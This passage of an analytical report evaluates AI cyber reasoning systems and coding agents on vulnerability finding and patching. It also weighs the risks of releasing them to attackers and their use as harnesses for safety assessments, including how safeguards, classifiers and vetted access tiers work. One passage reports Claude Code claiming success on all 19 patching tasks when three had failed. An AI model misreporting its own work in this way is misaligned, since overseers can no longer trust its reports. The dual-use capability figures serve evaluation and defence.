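which gives p ≈ 0.77 and q ≈ 0.81. In that case, the first three trials would leave only about three vulnerabilities within the agent's reach. Extra attempts could not explain most of the hybrid's 12 finds, so sharing files with the fuzzer must have helped.

A more realistic assumption is that the chance varies gradually from one vulnerability to the next. A beta distribution, a common way to describe how a probability varies, can fit the same two figures. It predicts that three more trials would find about 21 of the 60 vulnerabilities Claude Code had missed, or roughly 19 of the 54 if the fuzzer's six finds were no easier than the rest. Either number is more than the hybrid found, so extra attempts could account for the whole increase from 82.2% to 86.2%.

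OpenSSF's totals don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. The team could find out by giving Claude Code, without the fuzzer, three more trials on each of the same 54 vulnerabilities. At about $17 a trial, the model charges would come to around $2,800.

### Five agents from search to patch

The team also ran five combinations of agent and model through both stages on 51 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final, using the same prompts for all five. A vulnerability counts if the agent succeeded in at least one of three trials, and the fixing rate covers only vulnerabilities the agent had found.

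| Agent and model | Found | Fixed, of those found | Found and fixed | Model cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 (92%) | 42 (89%) | 82% | $9.52 |
| Opencode, GLM-5.1 | 43 (84%) | 35 (81%) | 69% | $1.73 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 (61%) | 29 (94%) | 57% | $1.55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 (59%) | 28 (93%) | 55% | $1.15 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 (45%) | 16 (70%) | 31% | $0.91 |

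The table cannot show how much the choice of agent matters, because no model appears in two different agents. Codex might do better than Claude Code with the same model, but here it ran a small one. With Claude Code as the agent, changing the model from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the share found and fixed by 51 points, far more than the hybrid gained on the larger test.

Finding 47 of 51 vulnerabilities is impressive for an agent with no specialised pipeline, though Opus 4.6 is newer than the public archive of the final's challenges, so some of them may have been in its training data. The result also makes FuzzingBrain V2's lead over Claude Code harder to interpret, because in V2's test Claude Code found only 65% of the final's C vulnerabilities with the slightly older Opus 4.5. Part of that lead may have come from how the V2 team ran Claude Code, although the two tests used different selections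 of vulnerabilities.

At the end of November 2026, OpenSSF's published results included no complete finalist system, and someone would have to finish porting one before it could be tested. But an evaluator could already take a bug-finding part of Atlantis from the OpenSSF registry, run it with Opus 4.6 and compare it with Claude Code. Under CRSBench's limits, three trials on each of the 304 vulnerabilities would cost at most about $27,000 in model charges.

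### Patching with the same model

CRSBench leaves little room for an engineered patcher to beat a plain coding agent. Three coding agents each made 912 attempts to fix its vulnerabilities. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.3% of them, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86.6% and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in 86.3%. To succeed, a patch had to stop several variants of the original PoV and pass the project's tests. The success rate fell to about 75% when the correct patch changed 14 or more lines. People did not review all these patches, so some that counted as successes are probably wrong. A system with better checks could produce correct patches in those cases without raising its official score.

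*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between plain and specialised agents. The study rebuilt three designs that the AIxCC finalists had used and ran them on 19 Java vulnerabilities from the competition's delta scans. Each system received the source code, the change that introduced the bug and a working PoV.

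The first design is a fixed workflow that collects the relevant functions, asks the model for a patch, tests it and repeats. The second is a single agent that decides when to search, edit or test, using tools made for patching. The third is a multi-agent design, with separate agents for jobs such as finding relevant code, diagnosing the fault and writing the patch. The fourth system is Claude Code.

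| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 (of 19) | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Multi-agent | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

In the Sonnet 4.5 column, only the elicitation harness changes, and the plain coding agent, Claude Code, ranks first. Xu and colleagues think its general-purpose tools explain the result. The specialised agents could search the code only in ways their designers had provided for, while Claude Code could write and run scripts to get whatever information it needed. Several of the researchers had helped build FuzzingBrain, so they had no obvious reason to favour Claude Code.

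Claude Code's lead over the single agent is small, however. Claude Code fixed five vulnerabilities that the single agent missed, and the single agent fixed two that Claude Code missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Claude Code's lead over the multi-agent design, 16 to 8, is harder to explain by chance. Together, Claude Code and the single agent fixed 18 of the 19 vulnerabilities, so the single agent could still be useful as a second attempt.

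Claude Code also reported success on all 19 tasks and was wrong about three. One of the three was an infinite loop in the coordination software ZooKeeper, where Claude Code stopped after its first change without testing the patch against every PoV. A contest system would have run those tests automatically and sent the failure back to the model. An evaluator could get this benefit without the rest of a cyber reasoning system by adding a short script to Claude Code that runs the tests and prompts it to continue.

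Whether an engineered system uses fewer tokens than Claude Code depends on the system's design. Claude Code used between about 100,000 and 370,000 tokens on the tasks it fixed, while the fixed workflow with the same model usually needed fewer than 80,000. The single agent also often used fewer tokens than Claude Code, but it used more than two million on each of two tasks. Claude Code never took more than 12 minutes on a successful patch, while some of the other designs ran for more than half an hour.

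The study tested new implementations of the finalists' designs, not the released systems. It also counted a patch as correct if it passed the PoVs and functional tests, so some of the 16 might have failed the kind of review Zhang and colleagues did.

### Do stronger models need less help?

The plain agents may have done well because stronger models can do on their own what the engineering used to do for them. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* using DeepSec, an open-source scanner that selects suspicious files and has an agent investigate them. They scanned a real program whose vulnerabilities were not yet public, first with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed prompt and a map of which functions call each other. They averaged two runs for each model and gave more weight to serious vulnerabilities.

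The extra help raised the score by 86% for the small open-weight model Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Composer-2.5. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the gain was 2%, less than the normal variation between runs. With only four models, the decline in gains as models get stronger could be partly a coincidence, and Starace's test on general-assistant tasks found no such decline.

The experiment changed the information the model had about the program, which a strong model can often work out by reading the code. A fuzzer or debugger instead provides information from running the program. FuzzingBrain V2 found eight fewer vulnerabilities without its tools for running and tracing the program, even with Opus 4.5. The parts of an AIxCC system that supply context or divide a problem into small steps may therefore lose their value sooner than the parts that execute code.

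General-purpose agents can also perform poorly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on a small set of software-repair tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, which researchers designed for such work, and 34% in a generalist agent. Claude Code is itself heavily engineered, and Anthropic develops it alongside the models it runs. An assessment that replaced Atlantis with a basic command-line loop could badly underestimate a model.

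### TrendAI's claim of 97% on CyberGym

The security vendor TrendAI (2026) announced on 26 August that its AESIR system had scored 97% on CyberGym, nearly four points more than the previous leader. In the accompanying post, *Ranked First on CyberGym*, the company says that AESIR mainly uses Claude Opus 4.6 and scored more than 12 points above the newer GPT-5.6 Sol (84.5%) and Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%). It concludes that a better model adds a few percentage points, while a better system adds 50.

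CyberGym contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the version of the test used for the leaderboard, according to Wang, Shi and colleagues in *CyberGym*, the agent receives a description of the bug and the code before the fix. It must write an input that crashes that code but not the fixed version. Having the description spares the agent much of the search that an AIxCC system has to do. The leaderboard also counts a vulnerability as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it lists the number of attempts beside each score. TrendAI's post does not give that number. The 97% and the rival scores above are as TrendAI reports them.

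Even if the score is exactly right, it does not measure what engineering adds to Opus 4.6. AESIR uses seven models from four companies, and Opus handled only about 31% of the solved tasks. Another 30% needed no model during the run. Isolating the system's effect would require comparing AESIR with Opus 4.6 as its only model against a plain agent using Opus 4.6, and TrendAI's post gives neither score.

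AESIR also had help that an agent new to the tasks would lack. TrendAI developed it over 60 rounds and gave it a store of more than 15,500 inputs that had triggered earlier bugs in over 180 projects. The system adds to this store after each task and reuses successful inputs on related ones, so some of the 97% may reflect practice on the benchmark itself. A test on new projects would show how much of the advantage carries over.

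The benchmark's history is another reason to doubt that models matter so little. In the original *CyberGym* paper, the best combinations of agent and model solved only about 20% of the tasks. TrendAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now solves 84.5%. Better agents and more attempts probably contributed to that rise, but the rise is much larger than AESIR's lead of 12.5 points. TrendAI also cites the AI Cyber Challenge as evidence that systems matter more than models, but stability and accuracy decided that contest, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the effect of better engineering with that of a better model.

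### Separating the model from the fuzzer

Let S(h, ∅) be a system's score with the model switched off. The model's contribution to bug finding is then S(h, m) − S(h, ∅), where both runs use the same machines, time and starting files. For patching, the model-off run is unnecessary because every finalist would score zero on patching without a model.

CRSBench's figures illustrate the calculation, assuming that a system with both tools would find everything the two found in separate runs. The agent found 244 vulnerabilities, the fuzzer found 80, and together they found 250. Adding the agent to the fuzzer therefore gained 170, while adding the fuzzer to the agent gained six. Both found the other 74, and the credit for those depends on which tool the evaluator starts with. The Shapley value from game theory splits them equally, which gives the agent 170 + 37 = 207 and the fuzzer 6 + 37 = 43.

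For a safety assessment, the most useful of these numbers is probably 170, the number of bugs the agent found that the fuzzer did not. Anyone can already download a fuzzer, so the assessment needs to measure how many more bugs they could find with the model. Counting all 244 of the agent's finds as new capability would include 74 that the fuzzer could find anyway.

OpenSSF's sample configuration for CRSBench already runs a fuzzing component from Atlantis with the model proxy switched off, so the user needs no API key. Zhang and colleagues used the same component for their fuzzing baseline. In a system that relies on models throughout, such as RoboDuck, switching off the proxy might leave agents waiting or retrying instead of freeing their processors for the fuzzers. An evaluator would need to check that the fuzzers still ran normally, because a slowdown would make the model's contribution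 look too large.

The starting files can cause the opposite error. If a model wrote some of them during an earlier run, a fuzzer that uses them still benefits from the model. This could affect TrendAI's figure of 30% solved without AI, because its fuzzer starts from stored inputs, some of which the company's models may have produced. A clean run would use only files that existed before the model did any work.

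An evaluator can also test the model without a fuzzer. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which has 77 challenges from 43 projects, comes close to this by giving the model only three tools. One provides the task, one runs commands in a container without network access, and one passes an input to the compiled fuzz target. The model cannot reach the target any other way, which makes direct fuzzing hard. An agent with fewer restrictions might start a fuzzer from the command line, so an evaluator would want to search Claude Code's logs for any fuzzing it started before attributing all 170 extra finds on CRSBench to Opus 4.6's own reasoning.

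## Can attackers use the released systems?

Attackers can download the systems like anyone else and use them to look for new faults in open-source C and Java code. They would need a language model, and many of the best ones come from companies that try to block misuse. They would also have to turn the faults they found into attacks. For an attacker with a strong model, the release probably adds little to what a plain coding agent offers. It could be more useful to an attacker with a weaker open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's consent or monitoring.

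### What an attacker would gain

A released system would give an attacker inputs that crash a program, along with sanitizer reports that show where the faults are. The attacker needs the program's source code and a fuzz target for it. Projects in OSS-Fuzz have both, and the port of Atlantis has already found new bugs in several of them. But Google fuzzes these projects continuously, so the easiest bugs are probably gone.

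Attackers can't use the released systems against much of what they target. The systems can't search commercial software whose source code is secret, although newer AI tools can. *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (Help Net Security) describes a model from April 2026 that analyses compiled programs directly. The systems also don't test live websites. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by the security company XBOW in which interacting with a running site helped models more than reading its code. GPT-5.5 without the source code did better than the older GPT-5 with it.

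A crash is also not a working exploit. A TIMG file with a 200-byte comment stops the program, which could be enough to take a server offline. To make the program do something useful to the attacker, the file would also have to get past the defences in modern compilers and operating systems. Based on the figures in Bot Mutiny, even GPT-6 Cyber exploited only 55% of the Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced. Anthropic stressed that an exploit Claude wrote for Firefox in March 2026 worked only in a test setting. An attacker with a reliable exploit still has to deliver it to a vulnerable machine, move through the network and avoid detection, and the AIxCC systems do none of these things.

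These missing steps are less of an obstacle than they were in August 2025, because newer models can do more of them. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox security patches, built eight working exploits by itself. A list of crashes is therefore more useful now to an attacker with access to such a model.

### Safeguards and vetted access

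OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse some cyber requests. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that block requests they flag as dangerous. Neither company can block all searches for vulnerabilities without also blocking defenders. A request to find a bug in an open-source library looks much the same whether it comes from the maintainer or an attacker.

Both companies therefore relax their safeguards for users who prove their identity and describe their work. OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now calls it Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates its two tiers to August. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three tiers in October. At the start of December 2026, the tiers were as follows:

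| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Sorting bug reports, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
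| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Everyone else gets the standard safeguards. In October, Anthropic told users that they could use its general models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that classifiers might interrupt attempts to confirm an exploit. Writing a PoV probably falls between the two, so a system such as RoboDuck might find a bug but be blocked when it tries to prove that the bug is real.

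Approval doesn't relax the safeguards on every model. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires an additional approval, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of customers would get it at first. Anthropic's programme covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but does not list Fable models.

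OpenAI acknowledges on its application form that the identity checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". They still make misuse riskier for the attacker. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares them to the checks that banks run on new customers, which tie each account to a real person. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability, also reports that Astra's restrictions are much harder to bypass than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

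### What the safeguards mean for independent evaluators

An evaluator outside the AI companies has to pass the same checks. A researcher working alone can apply only for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, neither of which covers exploit development. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions in December. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which could affect some government contractors.

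Some outsiders have gained access to the two companies' programmes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who were working for the password-manager company 1Password, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 under those programmes for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*.

Running a released system under these programmes creates practical problems. Daybreak is off by default, even for approved users. For models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to any API request that does not name the access tier. The AIxCC systems predate this setting, so an approved evaluator could unknowingly test a model with the standard safeguards still on. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. The example configuration for OSS-CRS uses such a key, so evaluators will have to change how its model proxy authenticates.

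False alarms can also lower a score. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude was blocking legitimate exploit research, and that an earlier message in a conversation could make it reject even a simple follow-up, forcing researchers to start again. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI about Astra, and Anthropic warns that even approved users will see some false alarms. An agent in a cyber reasoning system may exchange dozens of messages with a model while working on one bug, so a single false alarm could waste the whole attempt.

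The score may also depend on the account. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can make the model stricter with users it has flagged as high risk. If many requests for crashing inputs got an evaluator's account flagged, they could get a lower score than a colleague using the same model and system. Published results should therefore state the access tier and how many requests the provider blocked.

Ideally, an evaluator would run the test both with and without the standard safeguards. The run with safeguards shows what an unvetted user could achieve. The run without them better measures the model's ability, which matters if someone steals the weights or an equally capable open-weight model appears. Keeping test problems secret is also difficult, because Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, which would include any unpublished vulnerabilities used in the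 test.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker doesn't need an account to use an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can monitor and block requests and ban users only while they control access to the model, and that they permanently lose this control when they publish the weights. Some open-weight models also have few safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

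The main remaining limit is the capability of open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (released the previous November) on simulated attacks on company networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

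In the most recent cyber estimate, from October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the frontier. It looks closer on some individual benchmarks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and beat GPT-5.6 Sol, although TrendAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol the same score. Such small differences can come from the elicitation harness, and CyberGym leaves out much of the search an attacker would have to do.

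Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. A short delay gives defenders time to use the model first, but it doesn't limit who can use it afterwards.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands. AISI still values the lag between closed and open-weight models because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to prepare. For the AIxCC systems, however, the lag is already too short to keep attackers from using models as good as those in the contest. The finalists used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are older than both Claude models that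 GLM-5.2 matched. An attacker who puts GLM-5.2 into Atlantis would probably have a stronger model than Team Atlanta did, if the swap works. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one of its long network tests cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

The elicitation harness may matter more for open-weight models. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that these models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. Similarly, Galea Curmi and Wilde found that extra guidance helped a small open-weight model much more than GPT-5.5. If the AIxCC systems have the same effect, they would help most with the models that nobody can monitor. AISI did not try especially hard to elicit the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, so an attacker who did could face a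 shorter lag than AISI measured.

Even so, a plain agent may be enough for many bugs, as GLM-5.1's results on CRSBench suggest.

### Would anyone know about an attack?

It is unclear whether anyone has used an AIxCC system maliciously. A lack of public cases would prove little, because an attacker can download the software without registering and run it privately. Victims see the attack but not the tool that found the bug, and a crashing input from Atlantis can look the same as one from an ordinary fuzzer. A commercial model's provider might recognise the system's prompts, but no provider sees them if the attacker uses an open-weight model.

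Attackers may make little use of the original versions, because the difficulties that kept most other users away would also deter them, and they can get results sooner with a coding agent. However, OSS-CRS and the standalone versions remove many of these difficulties for everyone, including attackers.

### Does the release help defenders more than attackers?

DARPA and the teams presented the release as a way to help defenders. Andrew Carney, who ran the programme, hoped developers would use the technology to strengthen code while writing it, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. In DARPA's podcast, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits called for "a rising tide that lifts all ships" and said anyone could run the laptop version of Buttercup. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, expected such tools to let developers fix faults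 ahead of attackers. Nobody in the podcast discusses what attackers might do with the code.

To judge the release, we need to compare today's situation with one where everyone has the same models, fuzzers and coding agents but not these seven systems.

One argument for release is that the systems also write patches, which defenders need and attackers mostly don't. The best finalists' patches were usually correct. But when Mierczuk and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, few of the patches fixed the whole problem without breaking something else. They had chosen bugs with complicated fixes, so the result may not apply to ordinary bugs, and the models themselves graded most of the patches. Plain agents can already write patches, though, so the release mainly adds the finalists' code for checking them to what defenders have.

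Maintainers can also run the systems before attackers do. Suppose a project has ten bugs and a system has a 60% chance of finding each one in a single run (these numbers are invented). An attacker who ran it once would find six bugs on average. If the maintainer first ran the system three times and fixed everything it found, an average of 0.64 bugs would remain, and the attacker would find about 0.4 bugs. An attacker with a different model might find more, because models differ in which bugs they find.

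This works only if maintainers run the systems, and many are volunteers with little time or money. Some now get help from Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI founded with Trail of Bits and others. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 30 projects had joined by June, including cURL and Python. That is few compared with the 1,000 in OSS-Fuzz. The programme also uses OpenAI's tools, so it is weak evidence that releasing the AIxCC systems helped.

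The best reason to think the release does little harm is that attackers have good alternatives. Claude Code found most of the vulnerabilities in CRSBench without any of the released systems. Anthropic reports that Claude has found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software. Researchers also continue to publish new ways to organise agents. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents that shared information found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 projects, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The coordinated agents appear to have used about four times as many tokens. If attackers don't need the AIxCC systems because plain agents work well enough, defenders also have less use for them.

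The main argument against release is that finding bugs is much faster than installing fixes. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to complete a task. Jim O'Neill, the US deputy health secretary, said at the final that installing a fix takes an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in most other industries. An attacker who finds a bug can use it throughout that time, even if a defender finds it on the same day.

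Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the risk to users, because the changed code shows attackers where the bug was. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Open-source projects can also delay publishing a report, but the fix is usually public.

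Delays in installing fixes leave machines exposed to bugs from every source, so the release adds to this risk only to the extent that it leads people to find more bugs. The risk from a fixed bug also falls over time as most machines get the fix. A hospital that updates once a year or less gets the fix late and bears most of the risk until then.

DARPA could have limited the release to vetted defenders, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models. Instead, the open-source licences let anyone use the systems, and DARPA can't recall the copies. Vetting would have been most useful in 2025, when open-weight models were weaker and coding agents less capable. But it would have discouraged some of the volunteers the release was meant to help, and a skilled group could still have learned much of what it needed to build something similar from the teams' technical reports.

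The release probably makes little difference to attackers or defenders who have a strong model. It could make a larger difference to attackers with open-weight models, but the evidence for this comes from other elicitation harnesses. A direct test would be to run GLM-5.3 in Atlantis and in a plain coding agent, with the same budget and the same unpublished vulnerabilities. If Atlantis found many more of them, the release would have given attackers an advantage that no provider could take away.

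## Should safety assessments adopt these systems as a standard harness?

A released system could be useful as one of several elicitation harnesses in a safety assessment, but it would make a poor standard on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Neither company used an AIxCC system in the cyber tests it described.

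### What assessments use now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran four cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. One of them is similar to what an AIxCC system does. Anthropic built this test and named it OSS-Fuzz after Google's service. The model gets one of about 830 fuzz targets from 228 open-source projects, with no hint of where a bug might be. It has to crash the program and then gain as much control over it as possible. Mythos 5.1 achieved at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Claude Opus 5. It earned the top grade, for taking over what the program does next, 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

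In the other three tests, the model must exploit known flaws. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a full exploit. Anthropic used the elicitation harness that ExploitBench provides to everyone, and ran it in two ways. In the first, the model made one attempt of up to 300 turns. In the second, the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. This prompting raised the average from 11.80 flags to 12.61.

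OpenAI also relied mainly on benchmarks, but tested its model on real targets too. For its hardest test, it gave a plain coding agent a lot of computing power. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asking it to break in. Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, with web access and up to 64 subagents working on parts of the task. Experts supervised the run for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for a build that lacked some of the browser's defences, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release.

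OpenAI also hired an outside evaluator, Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of tests that uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The UK's AISI has published results on short cyber tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. An AIxCC system could not attempt the network attacks.

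### Elicitation rules and an early precedent

The rules for developers call for strong elicitation but don't specify any tools. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both what realistic attackers could manage and the tools the model will have in normal use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly calls for testing with the best available scaffolds.

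A developer could meet such a standard with an AIxCC system only if no better elicitation harness were available. The developer also has to judge what "best" means. OpenAI describes the results of its own attempt as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and warns that different scaffolding or longer runs could reveal more.

Google's Project Naptime showed in June 2024 how much specialist tools could affect models' test scores. Models had scored poorly on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta that included small programs with memory errors. Google's Project Zero security team gave the models a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, and let them reason over many steps. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the harder memory corruption tests. The team also allowed the models several attempts, so the tools don't explain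 the whole increase.

Naptime is good evidence for testing models with tools, but weaker evidence for using an AIxCC system today, because a plain coding agent can now run a debugger and write Python scripts from the command line.

### The case for a released system

The best argument for using a released system is that anyone can check the result. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test or OpenAI's internal benchmarks. If a developer reported a model's score with a particular version of Atlantis, a sceptic could run the same code, read the prompts and look for mistakes.

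Crashes are also easy to verify. A sanitizer can show, without an AI judge, that the TIMG library has written past the end of its buffer. Exploit tests often need a further judgement about which bug the model used. In ExploitGym, an AI judge decides whether the exploit used the intended bug, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model that was being tested. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so it added an agent to do this. Counting distinct bugs still takes some judgement, though, because a sanitizer can't always show whether two crashes come from the same bug.

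A shared system would also make budgets comparable. Both companies ran ExploitGym, but Anthropic limited each attempt to two or six hours, while OpenAI limited the tokens and set no time limit. So a reader can't tell from the two system cards how much of any difference in results comes from the models. OSS-CRS could give every model the same number of processor cores and the same memory, time and spending limits.

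The argument that an AIxCC system represents a well-resourced user is less convincing. A serious attacker in 2025 might well have combined fuzzers, program analysis and several models, but one in late 2026 could instead run dozens of coding agents at once, as OpenAI did. On CRSBench, a fuzzer added little to what one coding agent found.

### Narrow coverage and ageing code

The released systems find crashes in open-source C and Java programs, but AI developers worry about a much wider range of attacks. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to build working exploits for many well-protected systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, without human help. Finding crashes, however many, can't show that a model has reached this threshold.

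An attacker has to find a bug before exploiting it, so an assessment could use a released system to test the first step and other tests for the rest. This is reasonable if nobody treats the first score as a measure of overall risk. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the three models were almost equal at causing crashes, but Mythos 5.1 took over programs about four times as often as Opus 5. Counting only crashes would have hidden this improvement.

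That test also suggests a good use for a released system. All three models failed to crash the program in about a fifth of trials. Those bugs may be too hard for the models, or the setup may lack something they need. Anthropic or an outside evaluator could check by running Atlantis, with its fuzzers, on the targets where the models failed. If Atlantis with the same model crashed many of them, Anthropic's setup would have an elicitation gap.

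The age of the code matters less if the goal is to compare models over time. The evaluator can pin an exact version in OSS-CRS and accept its 2025 design, as long as that version still runs and accepts new models. Someone has to maintain it, though, and each repair could change the scores. To keep scores comparable, the evaluator could run the same old model before and after every repair. This works only while the old model is available, so an open-weight model would be a safer reference than a commercial one.

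The systems' age is a more serious objection when the goal is to estimate the most a model can do. A system with prompts and time limits designed for Claude Sonnet 4 may hold a newer model back, and pinning the system's version keeps those prompts and time limits in place.

### Scores near the ceiling

The FuzzingBrain team's own results show how quickly a test can stop distinguishing between models. In slides from a 2025 retrospective on the contest, Huang, Sheng and colleagues report running eight models through their system on 19 delta-scan challenges from nine projects:

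| Model | PoVs (of 19) | Patches (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 15 |
| o3-pro | 18 | 16 |

This is one of the few published tests that change the model while holding an AIxCC system fixed, although it stops at models from 2025. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 raised proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) from 12 to 18 and patches from 7 to 19. But six of the eight models tied at 18 PoVs. The test could not separate Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Claude Opus 4, so it would not be useful for comparing two models from late 2026.

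Harder challenges would solve this problem for a while, because the ceiling comes from the 19 challenges and an evaluator can run the same system on others. But new benchmarks don't stay hard for long. Top scores on CyberGym began at about 20%, and Wang and colleagues report that the developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models adopted it for their own reports. By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped it because scores were too close to the maximum, and OpenAI had retired two older tests for the same reason. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

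A standard harness would need a regular supply of new targets. The common OSS-Fuzz format lets an evaluator add a project without redesigning the system, but finding or writing suitable vulnerabilities still takes skilled work.

### Contamination

A model may also have been trained on the answers. For example, the training data for Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, after the challenges from the AIxCC final went online. CRSBench has the same problem because, as OpenSSF notes, it includes AIxCC challenges. Its login requirement slows the spread of the dataset, but one careless copy could still put it in a training set.

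OpenAI gives an example of contamination. In one ExploitBench task, it gave Astra the description and patch for a 2023 V8 vulnerability. Astra failed to write an exploit for it, but then recalled a different V8 vulnerability from 2024, worked out an exploit for that one and took control of the program. OpenAI concluded that its ExploitBench scores may be too high.

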